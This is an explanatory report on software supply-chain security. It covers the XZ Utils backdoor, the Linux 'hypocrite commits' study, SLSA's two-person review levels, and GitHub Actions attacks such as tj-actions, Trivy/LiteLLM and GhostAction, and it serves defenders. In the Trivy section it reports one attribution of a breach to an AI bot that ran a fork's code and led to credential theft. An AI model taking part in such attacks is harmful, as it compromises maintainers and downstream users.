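Several of Tan's other changes did go through another person. In November 2021, a different project, libarchive, approved and merged a change from Tan that replaced a function with a less secure one. Lins and colleagues could not tell whether the change was connected to the later attack.

In 2023, Tan asked Google's automated testing service for open-source software to disable a feature in its tests of XZ. A bot labelled the request "ready to merge" because Tan was a listed contact for the project, and it was soon approved. The backdoor later relied on that feature. A Google engineer explained that developers decide which parts of their projects the service tests. The approval therefore followed the service's rules, but it only established that Tan had the authority to make the request and did not show that the change was safe.

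In February 2024, Tan also added a stray full stop that disabled a check for one of XZ's security features. The repository lists Collin as the committer, and the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* suggests that Collin probably missed the error. Collin's own review found no sign of forged committer names. If Collin did read the change, it would have satisfied a two-party rule, because two people handled it.

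### The "hypocrite commits" study

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux's reviewers would notice deliberate flaws. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021), defines a "hypocrite commit" as a patch that fixes a small problem but also introduces a vulnerability. The researchers emailed a handful of patches to Linux maintainers under invented names. They planned to reveal the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, and to supply a correct version before anyone merged the flawed one.

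The researchers concluded that an attacker could feasibly introduce vulnerabilities this way. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated and disagreed, reporting in May 2021 that maintainers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches. The experiment was too small to estimate how often reviewers miss such flaws, and the lack of a reply to a patch is weak evidence that anyone reviewed it carefully.

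Many Linux developers objected that the researchers had experimented on volunteers without consent and wasted their time. The researchers replied that they had studied the review process rather than individual people, and their university's ethics board had exempted the work from full review. In April 2021, after the same research group sent more faulty patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper later that month. They wrote that they should have worked with the Linux community beforehand and did not want the paper to be a model for other research.

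The dispute also led Linux developers to re-examine 435 earlier commits from the university. Most were sound, but the board reported that 39 were incorrect and still needed fixing. These apparently honest mistakes are better evidence than the experiment itself that faulty code can pass Linux's reviews.

### How often reviewers notice a vulnerability

Controlled experiments avoid the consent problem and can measure detection directly. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in a small web application. None found all the known vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

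In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 participants code that failed to check its input safely, a common and well-understood flaw. Most had at least three years of professional experience. Many who missed the flaw at first found it after the researchers told them the code contained a vulnerability, but 60 participants (41%) still did not.

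*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 150 participants, some of whom were asked to focus on security while reviewing code. It reports that the request made participants eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when tailored to the code under review.

The detection rates from these online experiments do not transfer directly to a company's reviews. Participants were reviewing unfamiliar code and had no stake in the result, so colleagues who know a codebase might do better. But the vulnerabilities resembled ordinary mistakes, and a skilled attacker would try to hide a flaw more carefully. The effect of prompting is more useful in practice, because a company can easily ask reviewers to look for security problems in sensitive files.

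### What the four attacks have in common

| Case | Time until someone identified the harmful code | What led to the discovery | Whether an approval rule would have covered the harmful code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | About five hours for the first commit | Developers saw the new commits | Yes, but the server did not enforce one |
| SolarWinds | About ten months | FireEye investigated its own break-in | No, the code entered during the build |
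| event-stream | 46 days | A program displayed an unexpected warning | No, the code was in another package's published file |
| XZ Utils | 33 days | Remote logins became slow | Only the hidden part in the test files |

Only the PHP backdoor was in the repository as readable source code, and developers found it within hours. In the other three cases, people found the harmful code through its side effects or while investigating something else. No approval rule failed in the SolarWinds and event-stream cases, because the harmful code never passed through one. A rule could have covered the test files in XZ, but the attack also needed the altered archive.

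These cases cannot show how well review works in general, because attacks that review prevented leave little trace. An attacker who gives up on a project because it requires approval does not appear in any incident report, and a reviewer who rejects a malicious patch may take it for poor work. Attackers may have targeted builds and releases because review made it too difficult to get malicious code into the source. The record may also omit failures of review, since developers who found a well-disguised backdoor years after two honest reviewers approved it might fix it as an ordinary bug.

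## The two-person review requirement in SLSA, 2021 to 2025

A company that installs another organisation's software usually cannot inspect the review settings that organisation used. SLSA addresses this with a shared scale of numbered levels that describe how well a project protects its source and builds. Signed evidence supports each claim. The first version, published in 2021, required two-person review at its top level. SLSA's contributors removed the requirement in 2023 and restored it in November 2025.

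### From version 0.1 to version 1.2

Version 0.1 of SLSA had a single scale of four levels, which combined rules for source, builds and provenance. SLSA's *Requirements* calls for two-person review only at Level 4. Two trusted people had to agree to every change in a revision's history before submission, and both had to use strong authentication, such as a hardware security key. The same level required builds to run without network access, from inputs the developers had declared in advance. A team that reviewed every change but whose builds did not meet these rules therefore got no credit for its reviews.

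Requiring review of "every change" was another obstacle for older projects, because a single unreviewed commit from years ago made them fail. The SLSA project planned an exception, perhaps counting only changes from recent months, but left the details open.

Version 1.0 replaced the single scale with tracks, so that a project could get credit in one area without waiting for progress in another. Only the Build Track was ready. SLSA described version 1.0 as "less ambitious" than the previous version because it postponed Level 4 and all the source requirements. Version 1.1 added only clarifications, so for more than two years a project could meet the highest level in the current specification without reviewing any code.

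In July 2024, SLSA contributors were drafting a Source Track with three levels, the highest of which required review. SLSA's stated aim was that an attacker would have to compromise the accounts of two members of the organisation to publish code.

Three contributors met in April 2025 to work on a later draft. In SLSA's account of the meeting, they called two-person review "a controversial topic" and said the community had postponed it for lack of agreement. They took it up again because a revised list of threats showed that review was the strongest control against many attacks on source code. They proposed a separate Level 4 for it, so projects with one maintainer could still reach Levels 1 to 3. Version 1.2 adopted the proposal.

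### Why source was harder to specify than builds

A build has a beginning, an end and one platform that can observe everything in between. The Build levels grade how far a user can rely on that platform's record:

- **Level 1:** Build provenance exists.
- **Level 2:** A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance.
- **Level 3:** The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps.

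None of the SLSA Build levels requires code review, so a program can reach Build Level 3 even if one person wrote and merged all its code.

A source revision contains the work of everyone who previously changed the project, rather than the output of a single event. Two-person review also depends on facts that a platform cannot observe directly, such as whether two accounts belong to the same person. The July 2024 SLSA draft told organisations to strive to prevent duplicate accounts, and said that if they found any, they might have to review that person's past changes again. It listed the meaning of "identity" and the rules for robots as unfinished work. SLSA version 1.2 has no separate requirement on duplicate accounts, but its list of threats treats them as a problem for the software's producer to prevent.

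Projects also review changes in different ways. Some Linux tool projects still accept changes by email, and in Sourceware's *Bug 29615* developers of such tools considered what Level 4 would require. Someone would have to verify that enough reviewers had signed off on the emailed patches, and that the committed code matched those patches exactly, without even a last-minute typo fix by a maintainer.

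Contributors also had to decide how people outside the project would learn its source level. A later SLSA draft still left open how to communicate this information and where to store it.

### The four Source levels

Each Source level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The table follows the current text from SLSA.

| Level | What it requires | What a user of the code can learn |
|---|---|---|
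| 1 | A version control system that gives every revision a permanent identifier | Exactly which files a release came from |
| 2 | A history that nobody can rewrite, release tags that nobody can move, and signed records of each change to a branch | How the branch reached its present state, and who changed it |
| 3 | Continuous enforcement of whatever controls the organisation claims for the branch | Which of the organisation's rules applied to a revision |
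| 4 | Agreement from two trusted persons to every change to a protected branch | That no single person changed the branch, apart from permitted exceptions |

At Level 3 the organisation chooses its own controls, so a project could reach that level by requiring every change to pass its tests, without requiring anyone to read the code.

SLSA requires a permanent history at Level 2, except that an organisation may remove content to meet legal or privacy obligations, such as a court order to delete personal data. SLSA recommends, but does not require, that such a removal involve both an administrator and at least one other trusted person.

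### What counts as review at Level 4

SLSA defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes". As written, this definition excludes AI agents. The two trusted people may be an uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

In the login company's five-person team, a change that Chloe uploads and Dev approves meets the requirement. If an outside contributor uploads the change, Chloe and Dev must both approve it. SLSA counts the person who uploads the code, even if someone else wrote it, so Chloe could also upload the contribution herself and have Dev approve it.

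The two people must agree to the version that reaches the branch, including any edits made during review. If reviewers see only the net difference between the start and end of a pull request, they won't see harmful code that one commit adds and the next removes. An ordinary merge keeps both commits in the project's history, where someone could still retrieve the harmful code. SLSA's example controls prevent this by requiring squash merges. A company that disables squash merges to preserve its authors' signatures therefore needs to review each commit separately.

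An approval applies only to the context it was given for. If Dev approves the 30-minute session change for `main`, the approval does not cover an older release branch, which may lack code the change depends on. Well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a new release branch from `main`, are still allowed.

At every level, SLSA requires the platform to show reviewers a readable display of changes to plain text, but it only recommends one for images and other binary files. A project can therefore meet Level 4 even if reviewers cannot read the changes to files like the disguised ones in XZ Utils.

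Under SLSA, an organisation may permanently exempt trusted robots from review. SLSA defines a trusted robot as "automation authorized by the organization to act in explicitly defined contexts", whose identity and code "cannot be unilaterally influenced". Its examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to outside libraries, and bots that move code between repositories. The definition is stricter than the one in the July 2024 draft, which would have let a trusted robot approve changes and did not mention control of the robot's code.

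The release app in the earlier example would not qualify if one person could change its code or use its key alone. Even a well-protected bot can bring in harmful content. Dependabot, for example, may propose a library version that an attacker has published. An exemption is therefore safer for a bot that only writes a version number than for one that selects outside code.

SLSA's advice on changes made by robots is inconsistent. In its working draft of October 2026, the threat list calls for two people to review all changes, "even changes authored by robots", and tells producers to remove exceptions to their rules. In its example, a company exempts documentation files from review, so an attacker can submit a harmful program under a documentation file's name. Yet the same draft keeps the review exemption for trusted robots. A company that wants the stronger guarantee should not use that exemption.

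### Source provenance and the summary attestation

Level 4 also requires evidence that a verifier can use without access to the platform's settings. One of the two parts of this evidence is source provenance, the detailed record of how a revision reached a protected branch. It can cover who made the change, who reviewed it and which controls were on. The platform must create this record at the time of the change, because a record reconstructed later is easier to falsify.

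SLSA does not prescribe a format for source provenance, because GitHub, Gerrit and Subversion would each need different evidence. To spare users from interpreting many formats, the platform also issues a verification summary attestation, a short signed statement in a common format. It identifies the revision, the repository and the highest Source level the revision meets, and should also list the branches that pointed to the revision.

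SLSA describes how a verifier should use the summary:

1. Check the signature, and check that the verifier trusts the issuer up to the level it claims. A company might accept one platform's word for Level 3 but another's only for Level 2.
2. Compare the revision, repository, branch and level with the expected values. Without the branch check, a genuine summary for an experimental branch could pass for a release.
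3. Optionally, examine the source provenance to see whether it supports the summary.

The verifier has to consider administrators in the first step. SLSA advises users to accept a platform's claims only if the platform has enough controls to stop an administrator from briefly suspending the review rule.

SLSA version 1.2 is inconsistent about how to write "Level 4" in a summary. Its Source Track page lists the permitted values as `SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_0` to `SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3`, and the October 2026 working draft has the same list. However, the version 1.2 general page on summaries includes `SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_4` among its examples. The omission of Level 4 from the list looks like an oversight. Until someone corrects it, software that follows the Source Track page literally could reject a valid Level 4 claim.

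Version 1.2 also provides a separate label, `SLSA_SOURCE_TWO_PARTY_REVIEWED`, which a platform can add at any Source level. An issuer can avoid the ambiguity by stating Level 3 and adding this label. The label helps a team that reviews every change but does not yet meet the other Level 3 requirements. Such a team got no credit under version 0.1.

### Continuity: five revisions

Each revision has its own level, which depends on whether the controls were on when that revision reached the branch. Continuity, the unbroken enforcement of a control, restarts after any lapse.

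Suppose the login company has required review since it created its repository and meets every requirement of Level 3 throughout. Ben turns review off before the third revision and back on before the fourth.

| Revision | Review required? | Highest level in version 1.2 | Review continuous since | Met version 0.1's review rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Yes | 4 | r1 | Yes |
| r2 | Yes | 4 | r1 | Yes |
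| r3 | No | 3 | None | No |
| r4 | Yes | 4 | r4 | No |
| r5 | Yes | 4 | r4 | No |

The third revision can qualify for Level 3 only if the company does not list review among the controls it enforced for that revision. The last column does not account for the exception that version 0.1 left undecided.

The fourth revision returns to Level 4 even though it still contains the unreviewed code from the third. Its reviewer read only the changes between the two revisions. Level 4 therefore means that two people agreed to the latest change and to every earlier change back to the start of continuity, but not necessarily to all the code.

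The summary attestation does not show when continuity began. SLSA lists adding the length of continuity as a possible future change. A cautious user of r5 would have to find the start date in the source provenance and then check what the branch contained at that point. The company can repair the gap by reverting r3's change and resubmitting it with two people's approval. Reviewing the change without reverting it would help security but would not raise r3 to Level 4, because SLSA requires agreement before submission.

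This rule is more practical than the one in version 0.1, under which a single lapse could have disqualified a project indefinitely. But it also means an attacker who gets one unreviewed change onto the branch only has to wait for the next reviewed change for the summary to show Level 4 again.

### Tools and platforms

A hosting platform can enforce two-party review and still fall short of Level 4 if nothing issues the required attestations. The SLSA project is developing a tool that issues them for GitHub repositories. Each time someone updates a protected branch, a workflow checks the repository's settings, creates source provenance and a summary, and stores both in the repository. If a control is still on, the workflow copies its start time from the previous revision's provenance, so the record shows when the control's current unbroken period began.

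For Level 4, according to SLSA's June 2025 description of the tool, it checks that the repository:

- requires pull requests with at least one approval
- dismisses approvals when the code changes
- requires approval from code owners
- requires approval of the most recent push

These settings prevent most ways one team member could merge alone, but they do not fully match SLSA's definition. If an outside contributor opens a pull request, one approval from Chloe meets GitHub's review requirement, but SLSA requires two trusted persons. The same applies to a pull request from a bot without an exemption. Requiring two approvals closes the gap, as it did for library updates in the five-person team.

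The tool's recommended setup includes special accounts on the bypass list for legally required removals, but the description acknowledges that the tool cannot ensure people use those accounts only for that purpose.

The tool is a proof of concept, and SLSA's *source tool* lists its status as "in development". Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source repositories, recorded 18 stars and 17 forks for it in July 2026. Stars are bookmarks and measure use poorly, but numbers this low do not suggest wide adoption. SLSA's contributors hope the design will serve as a model for other platforms. gittuf could supply the access rules and identities on a platform that lacks them.

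Claims made under version 0.1 are hard to compare with today's Level 4. *SLSA*, from the Linux company SUSE, reports that the company's build service met all the Level 4 source requirements, including two-person review. A developer in the Sourceware discussion thought the service mainly handled software from other projects, trusting their signed release archives as input and applying strict controls to SUSE's own patches. If so, the claim is weak evidence that the original code had two-person review, and this arrangement would not have caught the altered XZ archive.

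Some companies have not moved to the newer versions. In November 2026, *SLSA compliance*, by the security company Fluid Attacks, still rated the company against version 0.1. It gave the company Level 3 for two-person review, which version 0.1 required only at Level 4, so the company did not meet the requirement.

### Why projects struggle

The most detailed evidence on adoption predates the Source Track. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain Security* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,523 issues about SLSA from 233 GitHub repositories, dated June 2021 to September 2023. The researchers used a program to group the issues by topic, then read 179 of them closely.

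Only 19 issues were mainly about two-party review, compared with 901 about difficulties implementing SLSA, such as generating provenance or maintaining its tools. This does not show that review is easy, because the researchers found many of the repositories through their use of SLSA's build tools, and SLSA did not require review in the last months of the study, after version 1.0 dropped the requirement.

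In the 19 issues, developers objected that many open-source projects had only one active maintainer and that suitable reviewers were hard to find. Some doubted that the security benefit was worth the continuing time commitment. Others asked whether pair programming, in which two people write code together, counted as review by two trusted persons.

Version 1.2 does not mention pair programming. Two people who write a change together may both agree to it, but the platform identifies only the account that uploads it. The second person would have to approve the change from a separate account before the platform could attest that both agreed.

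Tamanna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 19 practitioners from 17 companies considered SLSA promising but had trouble fitting it into their existing systems.

### Projects with one maintainer

A project with one maintainer cannot reach Level 4, however careful that person is. This was the main objection to including review. In January 2024, a contributor asked in SLSA's *Issues* whether the Source Track should treat open and closed source differently. Version 1.2 applies the same requirements to both.

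The contributors who proposed Level 4 replied that a lone maintainer can still reach Level 3. To reduce the work of review, they also recommended that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, so that reviewers would not have to debate details such as variable names. This helps when a second maintainer has little time, but it does not help a project with only one maintainer.

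In the issues that Tamanna and colleagues studied, developers suggested that lone maintainers could review each other's projects. Each maintainer would then have to make a relative stranger a trusted person, and attackers gained control of event-stream and XZ Utils in a similar way. The risk is smaller if the platform enforces two-party review for both people, because the partner could not merge anything alone. However, the maintainer would lose some independence and might have to wait for the partner before releasing an urgent fix.

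Lowering the requirement for small projects would make Level 4 easier to reach but less informative. A company choosing a library has reason to care whether one person, or one stolen account, could change it.

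## Build pipelines that run unreviewed code, 2021 to 2026

SLSA's Level 4 and a hosting platform's approval rules control what reaches a protected branch, but not what the pipeline runs. Pipelines routinely run unapproved code because reviewers want to know whether a proposal passes its tests before they read it. This is safe only if the run has no valuable credentials and cannot affect a later run that has them. Many pipelines do not meet that condition, and attackers have exploited them since late 2024 to steal credentials and publish malicious packages.

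### Why a rule on merging does not govern execution

Suppose the login company's release workflow needs a password to upload images to the registry. The company stores it as a repository secret, a hidden value that the hosting platform supplies to workflows. Chloe cannot merge into `main` without a colleague's approval, but she can push to a side branch, and that push can start a workflow.

GitHub (2026) explains that a run used the workflow file in the commit that triggered it, and that by default everyone with write access can trigger workflows. A workflow on Chloe's branch could therefore receive the registry password and publish an image that nobody else has reviewed. Requiring a code owner to approve workflow files would not prevent this, because the rule applies only when someone merges them into `main`. An admission check that accepted only builds from `main` would block the image,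 but most companies do not have one as strict as Google's.

OpenSSF calls a workflow privileged if it can write to any GitHub resource, has access to secrets, or can produce a sensitive artifact. GitHub's early defaults made most workflows privileged. Houwing (2026) reports in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that every run received a token that could read and change almost everything in the repository. In February 2023, GitHub made the token read-only for new organisations and repositories, but existing ones had to opt in.

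### Five failed assumptions

A review rule for workflow files controls which ones reach the protected branch, but it does not stop unreviewed ones from running on other branches. Tying each credential to a branch fixes this, because a run from anywhere else does not receive it. The UK's Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) does this with cloud identities limited to particular branches, and also requires code owners to approve workflow changes.

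**A privileged workflow can safely handle an outsider's proposal.** People outside a project usually propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. GitHub's normal trigger for these proposals, `pull_request`, provides a read-only token and no secrets, so maintainers could not use it to label or comment on them automatically. GitHub therefore added `pull_request_target` in 2020, which gives the workflow the repository's secrets and a token that can make changes.

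GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the newer trigger is safe if the workflow runs only code from the repository's default branch. But developers often want to test an outside pull request with access to private resources such as a package registry, so they have the workflow run the pull request's code. Even a configuration file or dependency in the pull request may then execute with the repository's privileges. The fix is to test pull requests under the `pull_request` trigger and have privileged workflows treat their contents only as data.

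Unreviewed code can also come from text that outsiders write, such as a branch name or comment. If a workflow inserts that text directly into a script, the machine may run part of it as a command. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) describes a malicious Python package that appeared ten minutes after a stranger left a comment. Workflows should pass such text to the script as a variable, which keeps it separate from the commands.

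**Only trusted runs should be able to write to a cache that releases use.** Pipelines save downloaded and compiled files in a cache to make later runs faster. On GitHub, runs that outsiders could trigger were able to write to the cache that release workflows read. According to Houwing, the researcher Adnan Khan showed in 2024 that even a run with a read-only token and no secrets could tamper with a release through the cache. That December, attackers tampered with the cache of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, and its release workflow then built two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. The fix is to give untrusted runs read-only access to shared caches and to build releases without any cache.

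**Reused build machines can retain unreviewed code.** Companies can connect their own build machines to GitHub. If they reuse a machine, a program from an unreviewed proposed change may still be on it when the next release build starts. As with SolarWinds' build server, the fix is to use a fresh machine for each run. Companies should also never test proposed changes on the machines that build releases.

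GitHub workflows use ready-made steps from other projects, called actions. Most workflows refer to an action by a tag such as `v4`, which the action's owner can move to a different commit. GitHub (2026) acknowledges that this can happen after a team has reviewed the workflow. Referring to an action by its full commit hash keeps its own code from changing, but the action may itself refer to other actions by tag. A hash also doesn't prove where a commit came from. Houwing notes that in 2023 the security company Chainguard showed that a commit in a fork could appear to belong to the original project.

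### How common the weaknesses are

In May 2026, about 152,000 of the repositories behind packages on PyPI had GitHub workflows. A scan of their workflow files with the open-source analyser zizmor found these patterns:

| Pattern in at least one workflow | Repositories | Share of the 152,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit limit on the token's permissions | 102,235 | 67% |
| Step referred to by a tag or branch that can move | 85,774 | 56% |
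| Value inserted directly into a script | 21,166 | 14% |
| Privileged job uses a cache that a less trusted job can write to | 15,371 | 10% |
| Trigger that can give outside proposals privileges | 7,025 | 5% |

Among repositories that used any third-party step, 91% had at least one whose code could change. Far fewer repositories, 1,348 (0.9%), had both the cache weakness and a dangerous trigger, a combination that an attacker could readily use.

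The figures for inserted values fall even more sharply. Outsiders controlled the inserted text in 1,396 of the 21,166 repositories. In 99 of those, the trigger always gave the run access to secrets. After duplicates were removed and permissions checked, ten remained in which the same job had both a token with write access and a stored PyPI password or key. The analyser cannot read a repository's settings, which may block some of these attacks, so the table gives upper bounds. Houwing also mentions a 2023 study in which researchers at Purdue and North Carolina State universities found injection vulnerabilities in many open-source workflows.

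Repeated scans of PyPI's most important packages suggest that bad publicity has a limited effect. The number of movable references fell from 7,446 on April 6 to 6,320 on April 28, while several attacks were in the news, then rose slightly to 6,406 by May 11. Most of the weaknesses remained, which is a reason to change the platform's defaults as well as warn developers.

### tj-actions: a trusted step changed

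About 23,000 repositories used tj-actions/changed-files, a step that lists the files a change affects. In March 2025 an attacker moved all its version tags to a malicious commit. Heaton (2026) reports in *Tags move, so lock what your build pipeline runs* that pipelines using any of the tags then printed their secrets in their build logs. Anyone can read those logs on a public repository. The affected projects had not changed their own workflows, so their reviewers had nothing to review.

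The attack began in November 2024, when an attacker stole a maintainer's token from spotbugs, a tool for finding bugs in Java code, after its workflow ran a fork's code under `pull_request_target`. The theft led to the compromise of another common workflow step, reviewdog/action-setup. Houwing says that compromise most likely exposed the tj-actions bot's access token, which could be used to move the tags.

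The figure of 23,000 is better treated as a maximum than as the number of repositories that leaked secrets, as some accounts give it. A repository was affected only if its pipeline had secrets to print and ran the step during the hours when the tags pointed to the malicious commit. A workflow that referred to an earlier, legitimate commit by its full hash would have been safe. A year later, 336 Python packages still referred to the step by a tag or branch.

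### Trivy and LiteLLM: a credential outlived the clean-up

Trivy is an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. Attackers first broke into the project in late February 2026, after one of its workflows ran code from a fork. Cipriani (2026), in *GitHub Actions is a trap*, attributes the breach to an AI bot, while Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. Both could be right if the group operated the bot.

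Aqua Security replaced the exposed credentials gradually. It suspects that the attackers used a credential that had not yet been revoked to create new ones. On March 19 the attackers moved all but one of the version tags of Trivy's GitHub step to malicious commits (76 of 77 by Kaspersky's count, 75 of 76 by others). They also moved all seven tags of a related step and published an infected version of Trivy itself.

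Scans still produced normal results while the added code searched the build machines for passwords and keys. Aqua Security detected the attack later that day, but by then the attackers had credentials from other projects. One of those projects was LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many AI providers, which used Trivy in its pipeline. On March 24 the attackers used a stolen token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly on PyPI. They did not need to merge anything into LiteLLM's source, so no approval rule on its branches could have stopped them.

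It is unclear how long the malicious versions were available. Kaspersky gives a period from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours, but also says PyPI removed them within three hours. Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service and users of its official container image were unaffected, because both pinned their dependencies to specific versions.

Estimates of the wider damage measure different things. Cipriani counts about fifty projects that contained credential-stealing code within a month of the first breach. Kaspersky's figure is for potentially vulnerable repositories, of which it counts more than 20,000. The attackers claim to have stolen data on more than half a million accounts, but they have reason to exaggerate.

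Trivy's maintainers assumed that replacing credentials one at a time would shut the attackers out. A safer approach is to revoke every exposed credential, and any credential created with one, before issuing replacements. Short-lived credentials also help because they expire even if the project overlooks them.

### GhostAction: the thief adds a workflow

In the GhostAction campaign, attackers used stolen accounts to add their own workflows to every repository those accounts could change. The workflows sent the repositories' secrets to an outside server. The security firm GitGuardian discovered the campaign in September 2025 and counted 3,325 stolen secrets.

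Some of these secrets were tokens for publishing Python packages. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reports that the attackers apparently never used the tokens on PyPI, which later invalidated them. One of GitGuardian's emails sat in PyPI's spam folder for five days, which may have delayed PyPI's response.

The campaign returned in October 2026. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) describes a workflow named "security-audit", with matching commit messages. The workflow also searched each repository's files and full history for cloud and AI credentials, including ones developers had since deleted. One target was an Uber project whose original author still had write access. Some repositories had been inactive for a decade, which suggests that the attackers used every repository they could reach.

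Reports of the campaign's size grew as the investigation continued:

- On October 9, Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) reported hundreds of repositories.
- The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reported more than 500 accounts.
- The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026) gave the largest count, and said the attackers had tried to extract 3,174 secrets.

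These counts of one campaign overlap, so they should not be added together. If the last figures are complete, at most about a tenth of the repositories contained a targeted secret. The 3,174 secrets are not directly comparable with the 3,325 from 2025, because the 2025 figure is for secrets that were actually stolen.

The attackers committed the October workflow directly to the default branches of the repositories that Socket examined. A required approval, with no exemption for the stolen account, would have blocked those commits. But a similar campaign, Gheist, used side branches, where such a rule normally does not apply. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports more than 13,500 branches that attackers had created through more than 850 stolen accounts. The best protection against both campaigns is to keep valuable credentials away from unapproved workflows.

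### Putting a second person in front of the credentials

GitHub environments, such as production, can each have their own secrets and rules. A job that uses an environment receives its secrets only after meeting its rules, which can limit the environment to certain branches and require someone's approval.

The login company could move its registry password from the repository's secrets to a release environment that accepts only `main`. Jobs on Chloe's side branch would then no longer receive the password. The company could also require approval before a release job starts, but the person who started the job can approve it unless an administrator turns on a setting that prevents self-review. Administrators can also bypass these rules by default, so the company would have to disable that too.

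Whoever approves the job sees a run waiting to start, which is much less informative than the changes in a pull request. The branch restriction is therefore just as important as the approval, because it ensures that the code has passed the review rule on `main`. Some of these restrictions relied on the name of the pull request's branch, which an outsider could choose, until GitHub corrected this in December 2025. *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that they would apply to the code reference actually running. The same update made `pull_request_target` always use the workflow on the default branch, so attackers could no longer use an old, vulnerable copy from another branch.

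An environment does not protect the registry password if malicious code is already inside the approved job, because a compromised build step would receive the password along with the legitimate steps. The company can reduce this risk by building the image in one job, without any publishing credentials, and uploading it in another that does nothing else. Each job should have a new machine, and neither should use a cache that test runs can change. Even valid build provenance does not rule out a compromised pipeline, as malicious releases from TanStack and Red Hat showed in May and June 2026.

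Least privilege limits the damage when these measures fail. Since 2021, developers have been able to set the token's permissions in the workflow file. The safest arrangement is to grant none at the top of the file and add only what each job needs. A test job with read-only access to the code can't move a tag or add a workflow. However, limiting the token's permissions does not protect a cloud password that the workflow also gives to the job.

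### GitHub's changes of 2026

GitHub released several protections during 2026. Some apply automatically, while others depend on an administrator or developer turning them on.

| Change | Default or optional | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The standard step for fetching code refuses code from forks in certain privileged runs (June) | Default, with an opt-out | Other ways of fetching code, and other triggers |
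| Runs that outsiders can trigger get read-only access to the default branch's cache (June) | Default, with an opt-out | Trusted runs can still save harmful files |
| Administrators can limit who and what may start workflows (preview in June, general release later) | Optional | Without a rule, anyone with write access can start them |
| GitHub holds suspicious runs until someone approves them (July) | Default in public repositories | Private repositories, and runs that GitHub does not recognise as suspicious |
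| A lockfile records the exact commit of each third-party step (October) | Optional, but administrators can require it | The recorded code may itself be harmful |
| GitHub blocks `pull_request_target` (from December 2) | Default in public repositories without their own rule on triggers | Private repositories, and workflows that an administrator allows |

Pinning blocks malicious changes to a step, but it also blocks security fixes, as the change to the fetching step shows. GitHub (2026) also added the protection to older supported versions. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that workflows using a major version tag such as `v4` received it automatically, while those using a commit hash had to be updated. Teams that pin their steps therefore need a routine for reviewing updates.

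The lockfile makes that routine easier. It covers steps used by other steps, which pinning by hand can miss. GitHub (2026) says Dependabot updates the lockfile in the same pull request as the step's version. If the protected branch requires approval, a colleague has to approve the change before the release pipeline uses the new version. Someone still has to read the new code, because the lockfile shows only that the code has not changed since the team recorded it.

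The hold on suspicious runs also requires a person's approval, but it is weaker than two-party review. The approver must have write access and have logged in through the website, so a stolen token alone is not enough (GitHub, 2026). However, GitHub's announcement does not require the approver to be someone other than the person who pushed the workflow. McCarthy and Ramati found that a recent GitHub control had stopped Gheist in public repositories but not in private ones. Zorz (2026), in *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign*, identifies the approval hold as the control that private repositories lack. The hold did not stop every attack on public code either, since Socket found that GhostAction's workflow had run successfully in some affected repositories.

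Private repositories are also exempt from the default block on `pull_request_target`, so a company with private code has to create its own rule to get the same protection. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) describes two trial periods in November, when GitHub temporarily blocked affected workflows so that their owners could prepare.

Trivy's developers blamed the February breach on a misconfiguration, whereas Cipriani blames a bad default that GitHub could have fixed years earlier. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* similarly argues that attackers were using features that worked as documented. Both explanations have some truth, since a project can avoid the dangerous pattern but many developers evidently do not recognise it. GitHub's changes support the criticism of its defaults. But InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays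 versus Signing* (2026) notes that the automatic changes are the more moderate ones, and that the strongest protections for publishing packages remain optional.

In March 2026, GitHub (2026) also said it would let administrators tie a secret to a particular branch, environment or workflow, so that a modified workflow would not receive it. It planned to stop letting everyone with write access manage secrets. If the company used the first change, Chloe's unreviewed workflow could not obtain the registry password.

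## Malicious releases with valid provenance, May and June 2026

Tying a secret to one branch keeps it from unreviewed workflows, but someone may still steal it. Trusted publishing removes the stored secret. On May 11, 2026, an attacker abused trusted publishing to publish malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. Three weeks later, attackers did the same to packages from the Linux company Red Hat. Both sets of packages had genuine signatures and build provenance, although nobody had approved the malicious code.

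### What the registry checks

Under trusted publishing, a maintainer tells the package registry which workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub can issue it a short-lived identity token containing facts about the run. The registry compares those facts with the maintainer's settings and accepts the package if they match. On npm, trusted publishing also generates build provenance automatically.

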